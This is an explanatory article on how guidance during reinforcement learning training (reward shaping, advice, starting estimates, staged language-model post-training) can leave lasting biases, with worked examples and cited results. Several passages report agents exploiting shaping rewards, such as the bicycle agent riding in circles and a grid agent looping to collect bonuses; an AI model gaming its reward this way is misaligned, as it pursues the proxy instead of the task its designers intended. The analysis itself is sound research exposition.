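# When human guidance during training permanently biases what an agent values

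## What counts as guidance, and when has it left a lasting bias?

In reinforcement learning, an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. This is slow, so the people running the training often help. They add extra rewards, tell the agent what to do, show it how, or start it on easier tasks, and at some point they stop. Whether the help keeps shaping the agent after that is a question in robot control, psychology and, more recently, language model training.

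*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an often retold case, in which an agent was meant to balance a simulated bicycle and drive it to a goal. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm gave the agent extra reward whenever it headed for the goal, with no penalty for heading the other way. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. They explained that the reward function favoured circling (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). The agent earned reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the other half.

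Learning to ride a bicycle can be described in the standard terms of state, action and reward. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), explained the simpler task of balancing to Danish readers. In that task, the state at each moment consisted of the bicycle's tilt, the speed and acceleration of that tilt, the angle of the handlebars and how fast they were turning. For its action, the agent applied a torque to the handlebars and could shift the rider's weight a little to one side. The reward is a number the agent receives after an action, and in the balancing task it was only a penalty for falling over. Forty agents needed about 500 falls each, on average, before they could stay upright for 1,000 seconds.

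A policy is the rule, usually a probability distribution, that an agent uses to pick an action in each state. To improve its policy, the agent needs some idea of an action's later effects, so many agents learn value estimates, which predict the total future reward from a state or action. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) defines the value of taking action *a* in state *s* in the usual way, as the expected sum R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where each R is the reward at one step and γ, the discount factor, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. The optimal policy makes this sum as large as possible. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate will never find out that it has underrated another one, so it also needs to explore by sometimes trying an action that looks worse, often by acting at random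 a small fraction of the time.

Klassen's slides reduce the bicycle problem to four positions in a row with a goal at the end. Every move earns -1, except the last, which earns 100. Suppose we add a bonus of 3 for each of the other moves toward the goal. A forward move then earns 2 and a backward move still earns -1, so an agent that shuttles forward and back gains 1 on every round trip. Riding straight to the goal from the far end earns 106 and ends the episode. Without discounting, endless shuttling is better because its total grows without limit. With a discount factor of 0.99, riding to the goal is better, earning about 103 compared with 51 for endless shuttling. The same bonus can therefore spoil the task or leave it intact, depending on how heavily the agent discounts future rewards.

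Randløv and Alstrøm's agent was still receiving the extra reward when it rode in circles, and circling was a good way to collect it. This shows that guidance can change which behaviour is best, but it doesn't show what the agent would have done if they had removed the extra reward and trained it for longer.

### The forms of guidance

Guidance means any help during training beyond the task's own reward. It can be extra reward, as in the bicycle example, or advice about actions. Behboudian and colleagues, for instance, trained learners on a grid with the goal in the bottom right corner and an adviser that favoured every move right or down. A teacher can also demonstrate the task. Schaal's *Learning From Demonstration* investigates demonstrations as a way to prime a learner's value estimates. For a language model, guidance may be a hint in the prompt (the text the model receives before it answers),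 such as part of a worked solution. A trainer who only chooses the order of tasks, such as flat roads before hills, is also giving guidance, even though every reward is the task's own.

*Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) uses "guidance" more narrowly, to mean only human input that biases the agent's exploration. That paper and *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2024) both follow Najar and Chetouani in sorting advice by where it enters the learner. Reward shaping turns the advice into a number added to the reward, value shaping treats it as a preference among actions, policy shaping incorporates it into the policy, and decision biasing applies it directly to the policy's output.

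We can infer little about where guidance persists in an agent from how it was introduced. For example, a bonus is introduced through the reward, but the agent's value estimates may still be too high months after someone has deleted the bonus.

### Four places where it can remain

After the guidance stops (withdrawal), its effects may persist in the reward, the value estimates, the policy or the learned goal. These are easy to confuse because a change in one tends to spread to the others. Looking at cases where only one has changed helps distinguish them.

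A bonus left in the reward changes the task itself. If someone forgets to delete the 3-point bonus from the code for Klassen's bicycle problem, then without discounting any competent learner will end up shuttling, even a brand-new agent that starts with every estimate at zero.

Guidance can also bias an agent's value estimates without changing which action it chooses. Say two actions are worth 10 and 4, and past bonuses have left the agent predicting 13 and 7. The bonuses have stopped, but both predictions are still too high by 3, so an agent that takes the action with the higher prediction still takes the right one. Potential-based shaping (extra reward equal to the discounted change in a score that the designer assigns to states) shifts the estimates in this harmless way, by the same amount for every action in a given state. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and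 Russell, 1999) proved that such shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged under stated conditions.

Guidance can also act on the policy itself. Behboudian and colleagues propose a method that pushes the agent's choices towards the advice early in training and then shrinks the push to zero. If someone stops the shrinking halfway, the agent may correctly estimate that lever A gives a reward of 1.0 and lever B gives 0.8, but still pull B because the remaining push adds 0.5 to B's score. The agent then makes the wrong choice even though the reward is the task's own and its estimates are accurate.

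The learned goal is what the agent's behaviour is directed at in new situations, and it may differ from the reward on which the agent trained. For example, a designer might make a platform game easier by always placing the coin at the end of the level. An agent that heads for the coin and an agent that heads for the end of the level will then make the same moves on every training level, and will collect and predict the same reward. If the designer moves the coin, the two agents will behave differently. In practice, agents trained this way often run past the coin to the end. Strictly speaking, this is still a difference in policy, but it appears only in situations that training never covered. Saying that an agent has a goal summarises what it does across many such situations, without implying that it wants something.

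Saying that guidance left a lasting bias can mean three things. The first is that guidance remaining in the reward changes which behaviour is best. The second is that guidance remaining in the value estimates or the policy changes the agent's behaviour without changing which behaviour is best. In the value estimates it can change which behaviour the agent learns, and in the policy it changes that behaviour directly. The third is that guidance has changed the agent's goal. This is a claim about new situations, and it can be true even of an agent that performs perfectly in training. The bicycle example is evidence only for the first.

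### When a bias is lasting

Lasting bias can be defined by comparing two learners that start out identical. One is guided for a while, and after the guidance ends, both train on the same unguided signal. The guidance has left a lasting bias if this further training does not remove every difference between them. Both learners should get the same total amount of training, since otherwise the one with more practice may differ for that reason alone.

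A guided agent should be compared with its unguided twin rather than with the optimal policy, because an agent can learn a poor habit without any guidance. If both twins learn the same habit, the guidance did not cause it. A lasting bias can also be helpful, as when early advice gets an agent past a trap in which its unguided twin stays stuck permanently.

How much further training it takes to remove a bias depends on the size of each correction and on whether the agent receives any corrections at all. A common way to correct an estimate is to move it a fixed fraction α of the way towards each reward received. After *n* corrections, the share of the original error that remains is on average (1 − α)ⁿ. Suppose guidance has left an estimate 10 points too high. With α = 0.1, fifty corrections reduce the error to about 0.05, which is negligible for most purposes. With α = 0.0001, five thousand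 corrections still leave an error of about 6. More training would reduce this error too, but if training ends there, the agent still has more than half the original bias when it is put to use. The bias never decays if guidance instead makes a good action look 10 points worse than it is, so that another action always looks better, and the agent always takes the action that looks best. The agent then never tries the good action, so it receives no rewards that could correct the estimate.

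No finite experiment can distinguish a bias that decays extremely slowly from one that never decays. Two learning curves that are flat but still apart at the end of training could result from either. Claiming that a bias is permanent therefore requires an argument about the mechanism, for instance that the agent has stopped exploring. Without such an argument, the most one can claim is that the bias was still present when training ended.

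Comparing behaviour can also miss the effect of guidance. Suppose two learners both pull lever A, which gives a reward of 10. The first estimates lever B's value at 9, and the second, because of something its guide once did, estimates it at 2. They behave identically at first, but then lever A's reward drops to 5. With α at 0.1, the first learner switches to B after three pulls. The second never switches, because its estimate of A falls towards 5 but stays above 2. The guidance had already changed how the second learner would respond to further training.

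Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, found something similar in language models they trained on answers to political surveys. They took models that leaned Democratic after three stages of training and trained them further on Republican answers. Models that had leaned Democratic since the first stage changed 28% of the answers in question, compared with 83% for models that had started out leaning Republican. After only two stages, the gap was much smaller, at 26% against 37%. The groups are also broad, since "Democratic" covers every model above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) makes a tighter comparison, in which models that were matched after one stage diverged when the next stage was identical.

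*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) describes small networks with different training histories that reached similar accuracy once their training became the same. A measure of how similarly they represent their inputs could still distinguish the histories, even in a test of 50,000 updates. This difference may not affect what the networks do, because the information they need for the task was about equally accessible whichever history they had. *When does a network's training history predict its future learning* (2026) found that, in small networks, knowing the history did not improve predictions beyond a careful measurement of the present state, provided that the measurement included a short probe of how the network responds to training. The history affected later learning through the present state. If the same holds in other models, a bias that ordinary tests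 of behaviour miss should still show up when someone trains the model a little further and observes how it changes.

### Why one pair of learners is not enough

In practice, two learners are never quite identical, because training uses random numbers for the starting weights, exploration and the order of the data. Researchers identify each set of random draws by a number called the seed. Even with the same seed, two learners receive different observations once the guidance changes one action.

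Chance differences between training runs can be large enough to be mistaken for an effect of guidance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) ran one algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the random seed. It then split the runs into two groups of five, whose average learning curves differed so much that a standard statistical test gave p = 0.0016.

According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), detecting a gain of 5 percentage points takes 16 seeds in each arm of a comparison when the scores of identical set-ups have a standard deviation of 0.05 across seeds. A gain of 3 points takes 44 seeds per arm, and a gain of 2 points takes about 99. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. A small number of runs can also understate the uncertainty. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, the uncertainty on two tasks was larger with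 20 seeds than with 3, because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

Some measures vary less between runs than others. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that a 35-billion-parameter model's accuracy varied more between seeds than between any of the data sets or training recipes tested, but its reasoning language was the same in all three runs. Three runs may therefore be enough to show a large change in a stable measure, but they usually aren't enough to show a small change in accuracy. Averages can also mislead. If guidance raises the share of runs that get stuck from one in ten to three in ten, the individual results matter more than the mean.

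### Language models and the word "values"

The same terms apply to a language model. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the policy is the set of probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. Training adjusts these probabilities in stages.

- Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text.
- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to reproduce example responses to instructions.
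- Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected, and trains the model to favour the chosen one more strongly than a fixed reference model does.
- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is reinforcement learning in which the model answers the same question several times and each answer earns a score relative to the others. If all the answers are alike, there is little to learn from.

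Many of these methods include a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a fixed reference policy, often the model as it stood after SFT. If the reference model learned under guidance, the penalty keeps pulling the new model back towards guided behaviour. Later training then does not use only the task's own signal, so the guidance has not been fully withdrawn.

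In reinforcement learning, a value is a prediction of reward, but in most experiments on language models, "values" are measured preferences or stances. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) put 550 questions on 11 contested topics to a model, collected five answers to each, and had a second model judge whether each answer supported the position, opposed it or stayed neutral. It then averaged those judgements to get the model's value on each topic. Liu and colleagues used multiple-choice survey questions on which two groups of people disagree, and counted how often the model's answers matched each group's.

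Both are reasonable measures of what a model will say when asked. They don't test whether the model would act on the stance while doing some other job, whether it would give anything up for it, or sometimes even whether the stance is about the topic at all. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, the trend they had measured usually reversed too, which suggests that the models had partly learned to favour certain option numbers. Such a preference might well survive a great deal of further training, but it would not be a political value. In terms of the four places, stance measurements detect a change in the policy on one kind of question. A claim about the learned goal needs tests in situations unlike the training.

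## Can extra rewards speed up learning without changing what is best?

They can, if the agent eventually pays back every bonus. The bicycle agent could profit from riding in circles because moving away from the goal cost it nothing. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell closed this loophole by charging for the way back. In potential-based shaping, with Φ(s) as the designer's score for state s, called its potential, the extra reward for moving from s to s′ is:

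F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A task with two paths illustrates how this works and where it fails. The agent starts in state s₀. If it goes left, the episode ends with a reward of 1. If it goes right, it gets no reward and reaches state s₁, where its only move ends the episode with a reward of 2. With γ = 0.9, going right is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so it is better than going left.

Suppose the designer wrongly believes that left is better and adds a plain bonus of 1 for it. Left is now worth 2 and right is worth 1.8, so any competent learner will go left for as long as the bonus remains. Now suppose the designer instead expresses that belief as a potential of −1 on s₁ and 0 everywhere else. Entering s₁ adds 0.9 × (−1) − 0 = −0.9 to the agent's reward, and leaving it adds 0 − (−1) = 1. Going right is then worth −0.9 + 0.9 × (2 + 1) = 1.8, the same as before.

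### Why the bonuses cancel

The same cancellation happens on any path. Let the agent pass through states x₀, x₁, …, xₙ. Discounted to the start, its shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(x₁) − Φ(x₀)] + [γ²Φ(x₂) − γΦ(x₁)] + … + [γⁿΦ(xₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(xₙ₋₁)].

Every term in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these terms cancel and the sum is γⁿΦ(xₙ) − Φ(x₀). If the task goes on forever, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded, then γⁿΦ(xₙ) goes to zero as n grows. That leaves −Φ(x₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy is still the best. Similarly, an action with value Q(s, a) in the original task has value Q(s, a) − Φ(s) in the shaped task.

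An agent can still earn positive shaping rewards on some steps of a loop. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a survey of shaping methods, corrects the common statement that loops earn none. The proof rules out an agent improving its total reward, relative to other policies, by going round the loop.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that this form is necessary, but in a limited sense. Unless the designer knows more about the task, any change to the reward other than this form or a positive linear transformation may make a worse policy look best. A bonus of 0.5 for going left isn't potential-based, but it is harmless in the two-path task because it raises the value of left to only 1.5, still less than right. If the reward at the end of the right-hand path were 1.5 instead of 2, right would be worth 1.35 and the same bonus would reverse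 the choice. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), for every shaping reward outside the potential-based form, there is some task in which it goes wrong. A designer who knows the rewards well enough to rule out that task can safely use other bonuses, but that knowledge also reduces the need for a learning agent.

### Why end states need a potential of zero

When episodes end, γⁿΦ(xₙ) no longer shrinks to zero. Suppose the designer puts a potential of 1 on the state where the left-hand path ends. Going left then earns an extra 0.9, and no later step subtracts it. Going left is worth 1.9 and going right 1.8, so the agent should now go left, even though the bonus has the approved form.

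*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two goals, worth 0 and 100. If their potentials are 1,000 and 10 respectively, the worthless goal looks better whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting the potential to zero at whatever state an episode ends in fixes this.

Grześ had earlier suggested dropping the shaping reward on the final move instead, but he shows in the same paper why that doesn't work. In the two-path task with a potential of −1 on s₁, the agent would get −0.9 for entering s₁ but never get the +1 for leaving it. Going right would then be worth only 0.9, less than going left.

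The rule also covers time limits. If the designer stops every episode after 200 steps, the state the agent is in at step 200 counts as an end state for that episode, so its potential must be zero. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. This is easy to get wrong, particularly when a program learns the potential from data, because the learning process doesn't push the potential of end states towards zero.

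### Which policy the agent actually learns

The theorem is about which policy is best, and an agent may not find that policy. This can happen with the misleading potential of −1 on s₁. Suppose the agent starts with every estimate at 0, replaces each old estimate completely with the new one (a learning rate of 1), always takes the action with the highest estimate, and goes right when there is a tie. On its first trip it receives −0.9 for entering s₁, which it still estimates at 0, so its estimate for going right falls to −0.9. It then learns that s₁ is worth 3. But when the next episode starts, its estimate for right is still −0.9 and its estimate for left is 0, so it goes left, earns 1 and never goes right again.

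An otherwise identical agent without guidance does better. Its first trip leaves right tied at 0, so it goes right again. By then it has learned that s₁ is worth 2, so it raises its estimate for right to 1.8 and keeps going right. One more trip to the right would have corrected the guided agent's estimate too, since −0.9 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.8. But the guided agent no longer goes right, so removing the potential later wouldn't help. The shaping has left a lasting bias without changing which behaviour is best.

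According to the Brown University slides, a terrible potential can slow learning and waste exploration, but the damage is limited because the optimal policy doesn't change. This is fair for an agent that keeps exploring, but the damage is permanent for the greedy agent above.

A good potential can speed up learning a great deal. Ng, Harada and Russell suggested using the value of each state under the optimal policy, which in the two-path task is 1.8 for s₀ and 2 for s₁. Right is then worth 0 in the shaped task and left is worth −0.8. In any task shaped this way, the best action is worth 0 and every mistake is worth less, so the agent can tell a good move from a bad one without waiting for the end of the episode. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) points out that the designer would need to know the solution already to use this potential. Its method instead uses the agent's current estimate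 of each state's value as the potential, and updates it as the agent learns.

Even the ideal potential helps only if the agent starts with suitable estimates. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) demonstrates this on a 25-by-25 grid. The two-path task shows why, again with a greedy agent and a learning rate of 1.

- If its estimates start at 0, a trip to the right leaves right at 0, level with the untried left. The agent still has to try left to find out that it is worse. On a large grid, that means trying a great many wrong moves.
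- If they start at −0.4, the first trip to the right raises that estimate to −0.36, and right is already ahead. If the agent happens to try left first, left drops to −0.8 and it turns to right.
- If they start at −1, an agent that tries left first raises left to −0.8, which beats −1, and it stays on the wrong path for good.

Shifting the potential can have the same effect as changing the starting estimates. If the designer lowers the potentials of s₀ and s₁ by 0.4 and leaves the estimates at 0, right is worth 0.4 and left −0.4, with the starting estimate in between. A constant shift like this does not change which policy is best, but Bahrpeyma reports that Müller and Kudenko measured an improvement from it in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network produces the estimates.

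### Switching the shaping off

A designer may want to remove the shaping once the agent performs well, but this can undo what it has learned, even when the potential was helpful.

If the potential of s₁ is 1, moving right earns 0.9 immediately and the last move earns 2 − 1 = 1. After trying both paths, the agent learns that s₁ is worth 1, moving right is worth 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, and moving left is worth 1. It goes right, which is best with or without the shaping.

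The designer then switches the shaping off between episodes. The agent goes right and receives no reward, and its estimate of s₁ is still 1. With a learning rate of 1, its estimate for right falls to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. It then collects the reward of 2 and corrects its estimate of s₁ to 2. In the next episode, its estimates are 1 for left and 0.9 for right, so if it is purely greedy, it takes left then and in every later episode. It earns the 1 it predicted each time, and never uses what it has learned about s₁ to correct its estimate for right.

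Left was not the best action before or after the switch. The theorem shows that the two tasks have the same optimal policy, but it doesn't cover an agent that carries estimates from one task into the other. Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem in 2012 to potentials that change during training, which includes removing a potential between episodes. As Bahrpeyma stresses, their result also guarantees only that the set of optimal policies stays the same, not how a learner behaves during training.

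Exploration prevents the trap. If the agent acts at random 10% of the time, choosing left or right with equal chance, it will go right about once in twenty episodes. One such trip is enough to bring the value of right back to 1.8, because the value of s₁ is already 2.

A smaller learning rate also prevents it here. At 0.5, the estimate for right falls to 1.35 and then recovers, because the estimate of s₁ rises while the estimate for right is still falling. At 0.1, the estimate for right reaches its lowest point, about 1.45, after nine or ten trips. Both stay above 1, so the agent keeps going right. But this works only because left is so much worse. If left were worth 1.7, then at a learning rate of 0.1 the estimate for right would fall to about 1.64 after two trips, and the greedy agent would switch to left permanently. No learning rate would be small enough then, because the estimate for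 right always falls by at least 0.33 at some point if the agent keeps going right.

### Shaping as a set of starting estimates

The drop happens because estimates learned under shaping are too low by Φ(s) for the original task. A designer can correct this by adding Φ(s) to every estimate in state s when withdrawing the shaping rewards. In the example, that raises the estimate in s₁ from 1 to 2, and the next trip leaves the estimate for moving right at 1.8.

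Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that this offset holds throughout training. He compared two learners. One receives shaping rewards. The other never does, but its starting estimates are higher by Φ(s) for every action in state s. Suppose that at some point the second learner's estimates are still higher by exactly Φ(s). Both then take the same action a, receive the task reward r and arrive in s′. The shaped learner's error, the amount by which its estimate was off, is

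r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a).

The other learner's error is

r + γ max [Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

These are the same expression in a different order, so both learners change their estimates by the same amount. By induction, the gap between their estimates is still Φ(s) after every update.

The proof requires both learners to have the same experiences and the same learning rate. To also behave alike, they must choose actions based only on the differences between their estimates. Greedy choice does this, and so do the two most common ways of exploring: acting at random a fixed share of the time, and softmax, which favours actions with higher estimates without always taking the highest. Wiewiora proved the result for Q-learning, the update rule used in the examples above, and noted that it extends to related methods such as Sarsa, which learns from the action the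 agent actually takes next.

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls these conditions unrealistically strict. That seems too harsh for agents that keep their estimates in a table, because two such agents that draw the same random numbers will choose the same actions and so have the same experiences. The objection is stronger for neural networks, where correcting the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others.

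Where the equivalence holds, a designer could replace shaping with guidance given once, before the first step, and would have nothing to withdraw later. Wiewiora recommends this for tasks with a limited number of separate states. Whether the guidance leaves a lasting bias depends, as with any mistaken estimate, on whether the agent keeps trying every action.

Starting estimates also affect how long the agent takes to first find a goal. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that this time can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the estimates are too low, but grows only polynomially if they are optimistic and the task has no chance events. A designer who chooses a potential is also choosing starting estimates, perhaps without realising it.

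### When the advice is about actions

A potential scores states, whereas a teacher often knows which action to take but not how good each state is. Wiewiora and two colleagues therefore extended potentials to actions in 2003. The shaping reward becomes γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the agent's next action. The discounted sum of these rewards still telescopes, but it leaves −Φ(s, a), which can differ between actions in the same state.

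Suppose a teacher correctly recommends right in s₀ and gives that action a potential of 1. In the shaped task, right is worth 1.8 − 1 = 0.8, while left is still worth 1, so an agent that takes the action with the higher estimate will go left. To avoid this, the agent must add the potential back whenever it chooses, which gives 1.8 for right and 1 for left. This also steers the agent toward the recommended action at the start of learning, because right leads by 1 when all the estimates are still 0.

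This still requires the teacher to think in potentials. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) gives an example of how information can get lost. An expert wants to encourage the same action in two states and gives it a potential of 1 in both. If the agent takes the action in one state, arrives in the other and takes it again, the difference in potential is zero (ignoring discounting), so the agent gets no extra reward for the first move.

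Dynamic potential-based advice was designed to let teachers reward any action they liked without changing which behavior is best. The agent learns a second set of value estimates alongside the ordinary ones. This second set predicts the teacher's future rewards with the sign reversed, and the agent uses its changing values as the potential. Once these values settle, the shaping reward equals the teacher's reward on average. The paper also argued that the shaping shifts the value of each action only by its initial potential. If all the potentials start at zero, there would then be nothing to correct, and the agent could take the action with the highest ordinary estimate.

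Both properties cannot hold together for arbitrary advice. If the teacher gives a reward of 1 for going left, the potential of left settles at −1, so the shaping reward for going left becomes 0 − (−1) = 1. Left is then worth 2, compared with 1.8 for the alternative, which is the same result as the plain bonus.

Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan herself, found the mistake in the proof. The original argument summed the shaping rewards from the first step of training, which leaves the initial potential. That is correct only for the first state and action the agent visits. For a choice at time t, the sum leaves the potential at time t, which is no longer zero. In the example, adding the current potential of −1 back to left's value of 2 gives 1, so right is again the better choice.

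Harutyunyan and colleagues had tested only good advice. On a 20-by-20 grid, with a teacher who rewarded every move right or down towards the goal, an agent using their method learned much faster than one without advice. An agent that received the same rewards as plain bonuses got worse over time, because it found a loop it could repeat to collect more bonuses. Since the two kinds of advice amount to the same average reward once the potentials have settled, the advantage presumably came before they settled.

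Behboudian and colleagues tested bad advice on a grid of four squares. The agent got a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and the teacher gave it a reward of 1 for every move away from the goal. With their discount factor of 0.3, an agent next to the goal earns 1 by stepping in. If it keeps stepping back and returning to collect the teacher's reward, it earns 1 + 0.09 + 0.0081 + …, or about 1.10. In their experiments, averaged over 50 runs, the uncorrected method never settled on the best policy. Raising the initial share of random actions from 0.1 to 0.3 or 0.5 didn't help, because the teacher's rewards had changed the task, and more exploration only helps an agent learn the wrong task more accurately.

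With the correction, the agent found the best policy despite the bad advice, but good advice now made it learn more slowly than an agent with no advice. The two-path task shows how this can happen. Suppose the teacher gives a reward of 1 for going right, and the agent starts with all estimates and potentials at 0 and moves them halfway towards each new observation. The first time the agent goes right, the potential of that action is still 0, so the agent earns no shaping reward and its estimate for right stays at 0. The potential of right then moves to −0.5. When the agent next chooses, it adds this potential to its estimate, so right scores −0.5 and left scores 0, which makes the advised action look worse. The problem fades as the potentials settle, but it occurs early in learning, when advice is supposed to help.

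### Advice that fades out

Behboudian and colleagues instead propose policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), in which the push towards advice decays. The agent learns its ordinary estimates from the task's reward alone. It learns separate estimates of the teacher's future rewards and adds them to the ordinary ones, multiplied by a weight ξ, only when it chooses an action. The weight starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode, so it reaches zero after C episodes.

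If a teacher wrongly gives a reward of 1 for going left in the two-path task, left scores 1 + ξ and right scores 1.8. An agent with accurate estimates follows the bad advice only while ξ is above 0.8. Removing the shaping doesn't cause the drop described earlier, because the estimate of s₁ never included it. But if the advice keeps the agent from ever trying right, its estimate for right is still 0 when ξ reaches 0, and without exploration it keeps going left. The guarantee that PIES reaches the best policy therefore depends on continued exploration as well as on the decay of ξ.

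On the four-square grid, PIES found the best policy even with bad advice. With good advice, it learned slightly faster than an agent without advice. The gain was small because the task takes only a few episodes to learn. The gains were clearer on the 20-by-20 grid and on cart-pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. On average, over 50 runs on the grid and 30 on cart-pole, PIES beat both the unadvised agent and the corrected method.

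These results depend on a choice of C that would be hard to make in practice. Behboudian and colleagues tried several values and reported the best one for each kind of advice. On the four-square grid they tested 5, 10, 20 and 50, and the best was 5 for bad advice and 50 for good. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't choose C this way. The best values on the larger tasks were 100 for the larger grid and 200 for cart-pole, but those tasks involved only good advice. The evidence that PIES recovers from bad advice therefore comes only from the four-square grid.

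### Potentials that change as the agent learns

Bahrpeyma's survey, which covers work up to August 2026, sorts shaping methods by the strongest guarantee that has survived scrutiny. Methods in the top class preserve the optimal policy exactly. The survey moves dynamic potential-based advice from that class to the bottom one, where the support is mainly experimental. PIES is in the second class, where the influence of the advice vanishes over time and the agent recovers the original solution in the limit.

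Devlin and Kudenko's theorem for changing potentials remains valid. Unlike the failed proof, it assigns potentials to states, so the term left after summing the shaping rewards is the same for every action. The shaping reward must be γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s), where Φₖ is the potential in use when the agent leaves s and Φₖ₊₁ is the one in use when it arrives in s′. The potentials must also stay bounded, or be fixed at the end of each episode, usually at zero.

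Modern systems can easily break this pairing because many store past experience and train on it again later. Suppose the potential of s₁ was 1 when the agent stored a trip to the right, and the designer has since changed it to 0. If the program recalculates the bonus for arriving in s₁ but keeps the old penalty for leaving it, the agent receives no bonus and still loses 1. The trip is then worth 0.9 × (2 − 1) = 0.9, less than going left. Recalculating both parts with the current potential restores 1.8. However, as Bahrpeyma notes, the agent then faces a new shaped task each time the potential changes, and recalculating does not settle whether it learns well under those conditions.

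The potential can also depend on the agent's own estimates, as in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*. Bahrpeyma argues that the theorem then applies to a much larger problem, whose states include everything the potential depends on, so it doesn't guarantee that the original task's optimal policy is unchanged.

Other researchers have used the gap in the necessity result to make other kinds of bonus safe, mostly those for exploring unfamiliar states. Bahrpeyma describes a method by Forbes and colleagues that subtracts every such bonus before the episode ends. Another method, from 2025, uses the agent's own estimates to adjust each bonus so that an action that is worse on the task's own reward never ranks above a better one. It kept the benefit of exploration bonuses on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with very rare rewards, where earlier corrections based on potentials did no better than using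 no bonuses. Its guarantee assumes that training ends in a stable policy. Lidayan and colleagues proved a weaker result for potentials that depend on the agent's whole history. If such a potential only rises and has an upper limit, its increases eventually become negligible, and the best policy under shaping comes as close as desired to the best on the task's own reward.

These results apply to rewards that a designer adds to the task's own reward. When a learned reward replaces the task's reward altogether, as when developers train language models on human preferences, training no longer includes an original reward, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply. Even for added rewards, the theorems describe tasks, not the neural networks that learn them. According to Bahrpeyma, it is still an open question how quickly a potential can change before it destabilises such a network.

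## Why might a learner fail to unlearn early guidance?

The shaping theorems establish which policy is best, but the greedy agent in the two-path task never reached it. An agent can fail this way for several reasons, each needing a different remedy. It may never try the better option again. It may try that option, but so rarely or with so little effect that recovery would take impractically long. Or its neural network may have changed so that it learns poorly even from good data.

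### The agent stops trying the better option

At a learning rate of 0.1, an agent that keeps its estimates in a table must try an action 22 times to reduce the error in its estimate to a tenth of its original size. How long that takes depends on how the agent explores. An agent with two actions that acts at random 10% of the time will try the action it underrates in 5% of its choices, so 22 tries take about 440 choices. With twenty actions, they take about 4,400. A purely greedy agent never tries the underrated action, as in the earlier examples.

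Bad advice about a long sequence of actions is harder to undo. Suppose the better route takes five moves, and the agent underrates all of them. Any other move sends it back to the start, and the only reward is at the end. If the agent makes each correct move 5% of the time, it will complete the route about once in 3.2 million attempts.

Designers often reduce exploration as training goes on, which can keep an agent from unlearning early guidance. If the share of random choices at step *t* is 1/*t*², an agent with two actions will try the underrated one less than once on average, however long it trains. If the share is 1/*t*, the expected number of tries keeps growing, so it may still be possible to prove that the agent recovers in the limit, but reaching an average of 22 tries would take nearly 10¹⁹ steps.

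A trainer can also withhold data by choosing where training starts. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, describe a task in which the agent cannot move between states. If training never starts in one of them, the agent's policy there never changes, even if it becomes perfect everywhere else. Similarly, if a trainer starts a robot only on flat ground and it cannot reach a hill, training won't change what it previously learned about hills.

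### A nearly certain policy learns slowly

Many agents adjust their policy directly instead of choosing from a table of estimates. In a softmax policy, each action has a number called a logit, and its probability is proportional to *e* raised to that number. Policy gradient methods change the logits in the direction that most increases expected reward. The change to an action's logit is proportional to the product of how often the agent visits the state, how probable the action is, and how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. If guidance has made a good action very improbable, this product is small, so the agent learns slowly even when the action is much better than average.

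With two options worth 1 and 0, we can calculate how slowly. Let *p* be the probability of the better option, and let *g* be the logit of the worse option minus the logit of the better one, so that *p* = 1/(1 + eᵍ). The expected reward is *p*. Raising the better option's logit increases it at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*), and raising the other logit reduces it at the same rate. An agent that follows the exact gradient moves both logits, so the gap closes at twice that rate:

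dg/dt = −2p(1 − p) = −2/(2 + eᵍ + e⁻ᵍ)

Here *t* is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Turning the equation upside down and integrating from 0 to *g* gives the time needed to return to even odds:

T(g) = (2g + eᵍ − e⁻ᵍ)/2

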